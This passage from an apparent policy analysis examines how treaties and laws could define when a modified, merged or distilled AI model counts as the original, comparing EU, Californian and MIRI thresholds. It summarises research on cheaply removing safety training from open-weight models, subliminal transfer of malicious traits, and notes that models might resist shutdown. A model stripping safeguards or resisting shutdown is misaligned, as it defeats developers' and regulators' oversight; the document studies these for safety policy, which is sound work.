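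Arbel and colleagues distinguish between "thin" identity, which links an AI's actions to a responsible human, and "thick" identity, which identifies an AI agent with stable goals that the law could reward or punish. They doubt that weights are always the right unit for thick identity. Anthropic, for instance, has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, partly because models might resist being shut down. This promise would reassure a model only if its goals belong to the weights and not to a single conversation or a group of copies.

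A treaty on weights can avoid much of this. A duty to guard a stored file stays the same even if eighteen running copies have been loaded from it, though the copies matter for a duty that limits how the model runs. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AIs but owned by identifiable humans, that would need a digital certificate for everything it does. A treaty could borrow the ownership part by requiring a registered holder to answer for every file, fragment and running copy that comes from Model A, without deciding how many models those are. Someone with a secret copy would not register, so inspectors would still need a definition to decide whether what they find is covered.

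### Hard cases

The table describes a hypothetical treaty that covers Model A by name, whose developer has kept the weights secret. The adapter for a public base model is a separate example.

| Case | Identical bytes? | Equivalent function? | Common origin? | Held under the reassembly rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten backup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One weight changed slightly | No | Almost exactly | Yes | Yes |
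| Internal units reordered | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4-bit version | No | Usually close | Yes | Yes, if the abilities survive or are cheap to restore |
| Patent-drafting version | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the abilities survive or are cheap to restore |
| Adapter for Model A, without the base | No | No | Yes | Only if someone has agreed to supply the base |
| Adapter that makes a public base dangerous | No | Only with the base | Yes, with the base | Yes |
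| Merger with an uncovered model | No | Depends on the blend | Yes, with both parents | Presumed, unless tests show the ability is gone |
| A quarter of the layers in each of four cooperating states | No | Only together | Yes | Yes, by all four |
| One expert from a mixture-of-experts version | No | No | Yes | No, without the rest |
| One secret share | No | No | Yes, but undetectable from the file | Only if holders of enough other shares have agreed to supply them |
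| Checkpoint from halfway through training | No | Partly | Yes | No, because finishing it costs too much |
| Rival's model with the same abilities, trained from scratch | No | Similar abilities, different answers | No | No, unless the treaty also covers that model |

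## When does changing a model create a new one in law?

When a company fine-tunes Model A to draft patents, the resulting model shares Model A's origin and most of its abilities, and gains a few new ones. Lawmakers have to decide whether it is still Model A, for which the original developer is responsible, or a new model for which another party is responsible.

Whether the holder of a modified model wants it to count as new depends on the rule. Under the EU's AI Act, making a new model brings duties, so a company that modifies someone else's model would rather have it count as the old one. If a treaty restricted Model A by name, the holder would want a modified version to count as new, because a new model would not be on the list. If a treaty allowed existing models but banned new ones, the holder would want the modified version to count as the old model.

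### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops a versatile model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the Act's preamble, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act does not specify when this happens. The European Commission specified this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

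Under the Commission's approach, whether a changed model counts as a new one depends on who changed it. If the original provider or someone acting on its behalf made the changes, it is still the same model, however extensive they are. A model's life cycle begins with its main training run and includes everything the provider does to it afterwards. Model A's developer could add safety training, compress the weights and keep training them for another year, and it would still have one model with one set of documents to keep up to date. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers combine techniques such as merging and distillation in ways that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, the answer may depend on who controls the weights.

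An outsider becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies to Model A, which took 5 × 10^25.

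Companies would struggle to judge which modifications are "significant", so the Commission gives an indicative threshold, which a modification meets if it uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For Model A, that is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is relative because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more computation. With a fixed threshold, fine-tuning on the same set of patent applications could make a company a provider if the original model was large but not if it was small.

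If the outsider does not know the original training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute one third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. For Model A, the substitute figure is a fifth of the real one. A company that used 10^25 FLOP to modify Model A would count as a provider if it could not find out the original compute, and would stop counting as one if the developer told it.

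An outsider that does become a provider has limited duties. It must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data, but it does not have to document the original model. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the outsider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are hard to confine to the modification, since nobody can test the risk of a set of weight changes without running the whole model.

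The April 2025 draft guidelines set a much lower threshold. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, an outsider who used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify a model would have become a provider, whatever the size of the original. Under the final rule, the threshold for Model A is more than 5,000 times higher.

The one-third rule seems to have stayed the same in 2026. The Commission's FAQ still stated it in April and added that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists changes to the AI Act from July's amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, and none of them affects the rule. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's page dates them to 18 July 2025 and listed no later version in May 2026.

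### California's derivatives and running total

California's legislature tried to regulate derivatives by name. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, defined a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. It then listed four types of "covered model derivative":

- an unmodified copy
- a copy with changes other than fine-tuning
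- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. The compute threshold was 30% of 10^26 FLOP, close to the EU's one-third, but it was a fixed amount, so an outsider fine-tuning a model originally trained with 10^27 FLOP would have reached it with 3% of the original compute.

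An earlier version of SB 1047 used a relative test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes an amendment under which a model stopped being a derivative once someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original model.

Read literally, the $10 million condition oddly excluded cheaply fine-tuned copies from SB 1047's definition of a derivative, unless someone also combined them with other software. The bill still partly covered cheap changes, because the original developer's safety testing had to address "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning, giving the model tools and removing its safeguards. The developer also had to be able to shut down derivatives, but only those it controlled.

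California then passed a narrower law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026 and has no category of derivatives. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies". A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model.

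If a second company does the reinforcement learning, the total computing power used to train the model is the same, so it would still be a frontier model, but the law may apply to nobody. A "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and it seems neither company meets that definition alone.

SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a report before it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law does not define the phrase, but it requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

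### The MIRI draft's limit on further training

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limits post-training, which is any training after a model's main run, to 10^23 FLOP. All further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, whatever the developer calls it.

Without that rule, a developer could take Model A's weights, call the next stage a new training run and spend up to 10^24 FLOP on it. The result would be much more capable than a model trained from scratch with the same compute, because it would start with what Model A had already learned. The 10^23 limit is one five-hundredth of Model A's training compute. It applies equally to the original developer and to outsiders, so no one applying the draft has to decide whether the result is a new model.

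### One fine-tuning run under four rules

Suppose an outside company lawfully obtains Model A's weights and fine-tunes them with 10^24 FLOP. At the chip speeds and prices assumed earlier, the run would take 1,000 chips about a month and cost about $1.4 million. The company could train on about 170 billion tokens, 2% of what the developer used.

| Rule | Threshold or limit | What the outsider owes | What Model A's developer owes |
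|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | About 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24 if the original compute is unknowable | Nothing as a model provider | Its existing systemic-risk duties for Model A |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 for the original model, which Model A does not reach | Nothing | Nothing |
| SB 53 | 10^26 in total, against 5.1 × 10^25 here | Nothing | Nothing for Model A |
| MIRI draft | 10^23 for any further training | It may not do the run, and its government must prevent it | The same limit on its own further training |

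The two Californian results depend on the scale of Model A's training. If its developer had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of about $280 million, both measures would cover the original. The outsider would still have no obligations under either measure. Its $1.4 million run would fall below SB 1047's $10 million threshold, and the outsider would not be a frontier developer under SB 53 because it had not used 10^26 FLOP itself.

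In the EU, it is less clear who is responsible for the altered version. One of the Commission's reasons for the one-third threshold is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should anticipate the effects of smaller modifications. But Model A's developer may never see the outsider's file, and the outsider has no duty as a model provider to test it. The outsider could still have duties for a product it builds with the model, since the Act regulates AI systems separately from the models inside them.

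The same run would have exceeded the threshold in the April 2025 draft of the guidelines by a factor of about 300, and it would be illegal under the MIRI draft. The rules differ this much because the EU wants to spare ordinary businesses paperwork, while MIRI wants to stop models from becoming more capable.

### What compute fails to measure

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It is an even worse proxy for how much a modification changes the risk, because removing a model's safety training or adding an adapter takes very little computation, and giving a model new tools takes no training.

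The threshold can also cover changes that make a model no more dangerous. A company might use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train Model A on court records in 20 languages and produce a better legal translator that is no more dangerous than before. The company would exceed the EU threshold and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties. A badly designed run that used the same amount of computation and improved nothing would also meet the indicative criterion, although the company could argue that there had been no significant change.

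A relative threshold also lets outsiders use more compute on larger models without crossing it. Anyone who trains a model from scratch with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be subject to the EU's strictest duties. Yet an outsider could use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train Model A further, when it was already more capable than most models, and stay below the one-third threshold.

The guidelines also have no rule for adding up successive modifications by different parties. If 17 companies fine-tune Model A in turn, each starting from the previous company's version and using 10^24 FLOP, together they use more than a third of the original compute, though none comes close individually. The guidelines also don't specify whether the "original model" for the seventeenth company is Model A or the sixteenth version. The MIRI draft would prohibit each of these runs, but its limit also seems to apply to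 one run at a time, so a developer might try to split a large run into several of just under 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would probably notice, because the draft requires approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

Whether a merge exceeds the one-third threshold depends on which compute regulators count. Averaging two models takes almost no compute, but the EU guidelines include both parents' training compute in the merged model's total. If the Commission also counted the second parent's training compute as part of the modification, merging Model A with a model that took as much compute to train would exceed the threshold. The guidelines leave this open, although for distillation they exclude the compute used to train the parent model.

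### Tests that rival states could use

The main alternatives to compute are tests of a model's purpose, risk or capabilities. The AI Act already uses a purpose test for AI systems. Freshfields' guide to the Act notes that, under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could become a provider without changing the model's weights. A purpose test works in a market because regulators can read a company's instructions and advertising. It is nearly useless between governments, because a state can describe a model as a logistics assistant and use it to plan cyberattacks.

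*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether a modification creates or amplifies a risk. It also recommends creating a database of models and modifications, and keeping the base model so that testers can run both versions and work out which one caused a problem. For domestic law, the combined test is better than a compute threshold alone because it would also cover dangerous changes that use little compute. But somebody has to judge the risk. A company's assessment is useful when a regulator can demand the evidence and fine the company for leaving something out. Under a treaty, the United States and China would have little reason to accept assessments by each other's laboratories of their own models.

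A capability test would depend less on opinion. Inspectors could give the original and modified versions the same tasks in, say, virology or hacking, and treat the modified one as new if it outscored the original by more than an agreed margin. But they would need access to both models, and the laboratory could train its model to do badly on the tests. States would also have to agree on the tasks, and publishing them would make cheating easier.

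A compute limit would work best for states that distrust each other, although it is the least accurate of these measures of change. Inspectors who find the chips can stop a training run before the model exists, without resolving a dispute over what the model would have been able to do.

The limit should be a fixed number like MIRI's. Under a one-third rule, a rival would have to trust the declared compute of the original model, and a state could exaggerate that figure to allow itself more training. Even figures reported in good faith are imprecise. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so the threshold for Model A could be anywhere from 1.2 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's exemption for the original provider would be even worse in a treaty, because it would let the most capable laboratories keep improving their models indefinitely.

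A fixed limit cannot be very low, though. At the speeds assumed for Model A, the 16 H100-class chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could perform 10^23 FLOP in about six months, but would need five years for 10^24. They could also train an adapter for the 4-bit version of Model A. MIRI's limit is therefore close to the smallest run its inspectors could expect to catch, and many dangerous modifications are far smaller.

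A treaty should use compute to decide when further training needs permission, but not to decide when the original model's duties stop applying to a modified version. If 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning turned Model A into a legally new model, a holder could end those duties by spending $1.4 million. The treaty could still add duties if capability tests showed that a model had become more dangerous. A state that wanted duties lifted could submit its model for testing and would bear the burden of proof.

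## Why might a treaty cover every descendant of a model?

If a treaty's duties survive modification, its drafters have to decide how far down the line of descent they reach. The broadest rule would cover every descendant, however small the change that produced it. The argument for that rule runs as follows:

1. Regulators approve a model partly because its safety training makes it refuse dangerous requests.
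2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove that training at small cost.
3. The altered model keeps the original's abilities.
4. Approval of the original is therefore poor evidence about its descendants, so the treaty has to cover all of them.

The evidence for the premises is strong, with some exceptions, but the conclusion asks for more than they support.

### How much approval rests on refusals

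In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, after training it to refuse unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the model scored zero on one test of written answers about biological threats because it declined to answer. After they removed the refusals and trained the model further on biology, it scored above human experts on the same test. A regulator who saw only the first score would have learned nothing about what the model could do.

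According to Baptista and Chen, the Chinese company Z.ai said it protected its 2026 model GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and by training the model to reject malicious tasks. When someone else runs the published weights, Z.ai's screening and monitoring no longer apply, and only the trained refusals remain.

Some models rarely refuse dangerous requests even before anyone modifies them. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Approval of such a model would have to rest on something other than its safety training, and removing that training would make its descendants little more dangerous.

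### What removal costs and what it leaves

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a 2023 result in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Meta trained that model on about 2 trillion tokens, which would cost about $1.2 million at the chip speed and rental price assumed for Model A. Undoing the safety training therefore cost less than 1/5,000 as much as the original training.

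Better refusals do little to stop people who run a model themselves from getting around its safeguards. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards regardless. Outsiders can sometimes bypass safeguards without the weights, if the provider sells fine-tuning. Gomes cites an experiment that compromised the refusals of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20 through the company's own fine-tuning service, though in that case the provider can withdraw the altered model.

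In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of what a model keeps after it is altered. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, in nine ways. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing answers, and counted an attack only if the model lost at most 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 and 0.93, so being larger did not protect them.

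General knowledge is only a rough guide to dangerous ability, but more direct evidence supports the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues cut gpt-oss-120b's refusals to nearly 0% while keeping its scores on benchmarks such as a test of graduate-level science. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that after Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

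The loss of refusals matters more in larger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) estimate a model's usable dangerous ability by multiplying how often it correctly answers questions on weapons-related knowledge by how often it complies with dangerous requests. Suppose a large model gets 80% of the questions right and complies 5% of the time, for a score of 0.04. If compliance rose to 95%, the score would be 0.76. The same change would take a small model that gets 40% right from 0.02 to 0.38. The researchers found that the gap between the two scores widened with size in Llama and Qwen models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They also found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed.

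Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, though much less than deliberate attacks did. One Llama model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. The patent-drafting version of Model A might therefore refuse less than the original, even though its maker only meant to make it draft patents. A treaty that covered only maliciously altered models would not cover that version.

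### Defences that might survive release

If developers could make their safeguards durable, approval of the original model would carry over to its descendants. One approach is to simulate attacks during training so that the model's refusals survive real ones. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences of this general kind to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. One defence, TAR, lowered the average harmfulness score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. A TAR-protected model published by the defence's inventors answered about 18% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45% for the unprotected version.

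The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. After tuning, one cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. They may therefore stop a careless attacker, but a treaty has to assume that attackers are competent.

Filtering the training data has worked better, because neither prompting nor further training can uncover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. More than 90% of the documents passed a keyword filter, and a small classifier could then judge the rest. In the strongest version, the researchers dropped every document the keyword filter flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute and did not measurably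 reduce unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of further training on the subject that had been filtered out of their training data. This was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not bring the knowledge back either.

The barrier is still low in absolute terms. Those 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the original training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $70 at the rent assumed for Model A. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be the larger obstacle for an attacker, since their harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. None of the defences they tried, alone or combined,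 withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied it with documents.

Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. But the filtered model had only 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The same paper reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, but other researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes.

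Partly filtering a model's training data seems to achieve little. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss-120b's data for hazardous content and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were about what you would expect from its general ability. Hacking knowledge would be harder to filter out than virology, since finding a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as fixing one. A regulator should give credit for thorough filtering, but only after testing how much of the hazardous capability an attacker can restore.

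### Millions of harmless descendants

Most derivatives do nothing that should concern the parties to a treaty. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, or about 0.3% of the two million public models the site already had in 2025. The true share of models with weakened refusals is probably higher, because not everyone tags their uploads, but many of those models are too weak to help anyone do serious damage. Much of what people do with the other derivatives is ordinary work. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights.

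Covering every descendant would require a large staff even if officials barely looked at each model. Spending one hour on each of two million models would occupy about 1,100 full-time staff for a year. The people of most concern would not register, either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will probably lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

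In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues against an American ban on open-weight models on the grounds that Chinese ones would spread anyway and might be more dangerous. A treaty that bound both countries would address much of this concern. Hedlin accepts that open weights need safety rules of their own.

The point about bad actors is weaker for people who publish altered models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, after which ordinary users can run it without special skill. A rule against republishing would prevent some misuse, even though determined criminals could still strip the safeguards themselves. Hugging Face already prohibits models designed for unauthorised access but enforces the policy unevenly.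 Stokel-Walker found that it had removed one altered version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking, while other models marketed that way stayed up.

### Narrower rules

A treaty could cover only those descendants above a set capability level. This would exempt most small users, but someone would have to test the models. Most of those tests would be redundant, because changes that take little compute barely alter a model's abilities. A single test of Model A with its refusals removed would be enough to classify thousands of lightly altered versions. Separate tests make sense for descendants that gain abilities, for example through long further training or merging with a stronger model.

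Another option is to judge the original by its worst plausible descendant. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a seven-figure computing budget, but unable to train such a model from scratch. For Model A, $1 million would be about 1.4% of the chip cost of training. The researchers then used OpenAI's own training tools to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

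On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss model beat o3, one of the company's closed models, by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. It also did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group judged the altered model to be below "High" too, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights.

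This test is much better evidence than a test of the safeguarded version, though OpenAI was judging its own product. Such tests also show only what the testers got the model to do, and attackers have years to find better methods. A treaty would need outside testers, and it would have to secure the altered model they created, since that would be the most dangerous version.

OpenAI also took into account that other open models already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b on most biology tests. This comparison is reasonable for one release, but Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up. If each of ten releases were 5% more capable than the last, the tenth would be 63% more capable than the starting point. A treaty would therefore need a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

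The idea of assessing a model's possible modifications before release has spread since 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends testing models after hostile fine-tuning and before release. Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and Z.ai, would allow full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for the base model and its possible modified versions. They suggest staged or restricted access for riskier models, and would suspend release if a model crosses a red line. Models well below the frontier would need only simplified testing, which would spare small developers the seven-figure cost of full testing.

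Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* similarly recommends widening access in stages, as the evidence allows. Z.ai first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports, and published the weights after further evaluation. Staging gave defenders time to prepare, but Anthropic's test showed that it didn't make the refusals any more durable.

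Whoever releases the weights should have to run these tests, since they can still decide against release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats release as irreversible and therefore emphasizes what developers do beforehand. The same duty could apply to people who republish altered models, though they could rely on the original developer's worst-case test if the alteration is light.

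### The form of the argument that survives

The premises justify a rule that regulators should judge a model for approval as if its safety training were absent, and that no descendant should inherit an approval that depended on that training. They don't justify registering every descendant of every model.

Under a treaty, the developer of an open-weight model would first have outsiders test a version with its safeguards removed and further training added, within a budget agreed for a simulated attacker. If that version stayed below the danger limit, people could modify and share the model freely, unless they added enough ability to require a new test. If it exceeded the limit, the developer could not publish the weights, and the treaty would continue to cover every descendant. Covering them all is feasible in that case because only a few known organisations hold the files. The patent-drafting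 version of Model A would need no supervision if Model A passed, but its maker would have to guard it as closely as the original if Model A failed.

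## Does a model trained on another model's answers descend from it?

If Model A failed the worst-case test, its developer would have to lock up the weights but could still sell access to Model A. A customer could save millions of Model A's answers and train a second model to imitate them. This is called distillation. Model A is the teacher and the second model is the student, which can have a different architecture and a different number of weights.

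### Copying answers instead of weights

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while a half-trained student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Engineers can measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. In the example, the divergence is about 0.23 with natural logarithms, and it would be zero if the probabilities matched. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the divergence over a large body of text.

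The probabilities a teacher model gives to wrong answers are informative too, because they show which wrong answers are nearly right. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network, the student, to read handwritten digits. It made 146 errors on a standard test, but 74 when it also learned from a larger teacher network, which made 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After one correction to its output, the student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, because the teacher's probabilities had shown how much other digits resembled a 3.

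A company that distils its own model has all these probabilities. An outsider usually gets only the written answer, so its student trains on that text as if a person had written it. The loss for each token the teacher chose is −log q(v), which is 0.51 for Canberra. Averaged over enough answers, this loss has the same minimum as the divergence, but the student needs more examples to reach it.

A rule that defines Model A by its weights covers neither method, because the student's file has a different hash and contains no numbers taken from Model A. The reassembly rule also fails, because the student's developer holds no part of the original. The EU's compute rule is not much better, because it doesn't count the teacher's training compute in the student's total.

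### What the student learns

In its 2025 report *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek measured the benefit of training on another model's answers. It trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its large reasoning model, R1. On a hard mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8% and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on these examples scored 72.6%. The same base model scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, without R1's solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the examples scored 28.9%, so R1's solutions did not make up for the model's small size.

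What the student learns also depends on which questions the teacher answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned student models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the students improved little on tests of knowledge and coding because they had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. They did much better on a narrow task when the training examples concentrated on it.

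It is less clear whether safeguards carry over. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them. This is plausible for a student model trained only on programming answers, which contain few refusals. But Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models produced less toxic text after training on ChatGPT's answers, so some restraint can carry over if it appears in the answers.

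### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also pick up traits that do not appear in the teacher's answers. They told a teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything other than number sequences, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the sequences. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

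Harmful behaviour passed in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that earlier fine-tuning had made malicious, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the filtered output gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while the original model gave almost none. The traits generally did not pass when the teacher and student had different base models.

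The paper includes a proof that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher tends to move towards the teacher, whatever the training data. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student with the old weights has the same J. One step of training to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's outputs changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is Δ·JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|², which is never negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, leaves it no further away. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

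Inspectors can't clear a student model just by reading its training data if it shares a base with its teacher. Someone could make one copy of Model A dangerous and train a second copy on the first one's harmless-looking answers. The second copy already descends from Model A through its weights, so a rule on altered models would cover it. Models from rival companies usually have different bases, so what passes between them should depend mostly on what the answers contain.

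In the language-model experiments, preferences and attitudes passed from teacher to student, which is weak evidence that a skill such as virology would pass through number sequences. But an ability did pass between much smaller networks, where a student trained on its teacher's responses to random noise learned to read more than half of a set of handwritten digits.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it alleges that the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

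Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The post doesn't include the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check this evidence.

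A larger allegation followed in June. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day, to operators affiliated with Alibaba using almost 25,000 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. After Anthropic published another report in September, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* put Alibaba's figure at 151 million queries.

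The US government has made similar accusations. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior technology official, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this and that Moonshot did not reply to a request for comment. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. Fable had only recently come out when Kratsios made the accusation, so its answers could probably have affected only the later stages of K3's training.

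Three American security agencies then accused six companies of distillation campaigns, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three that Anthropic named in February. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

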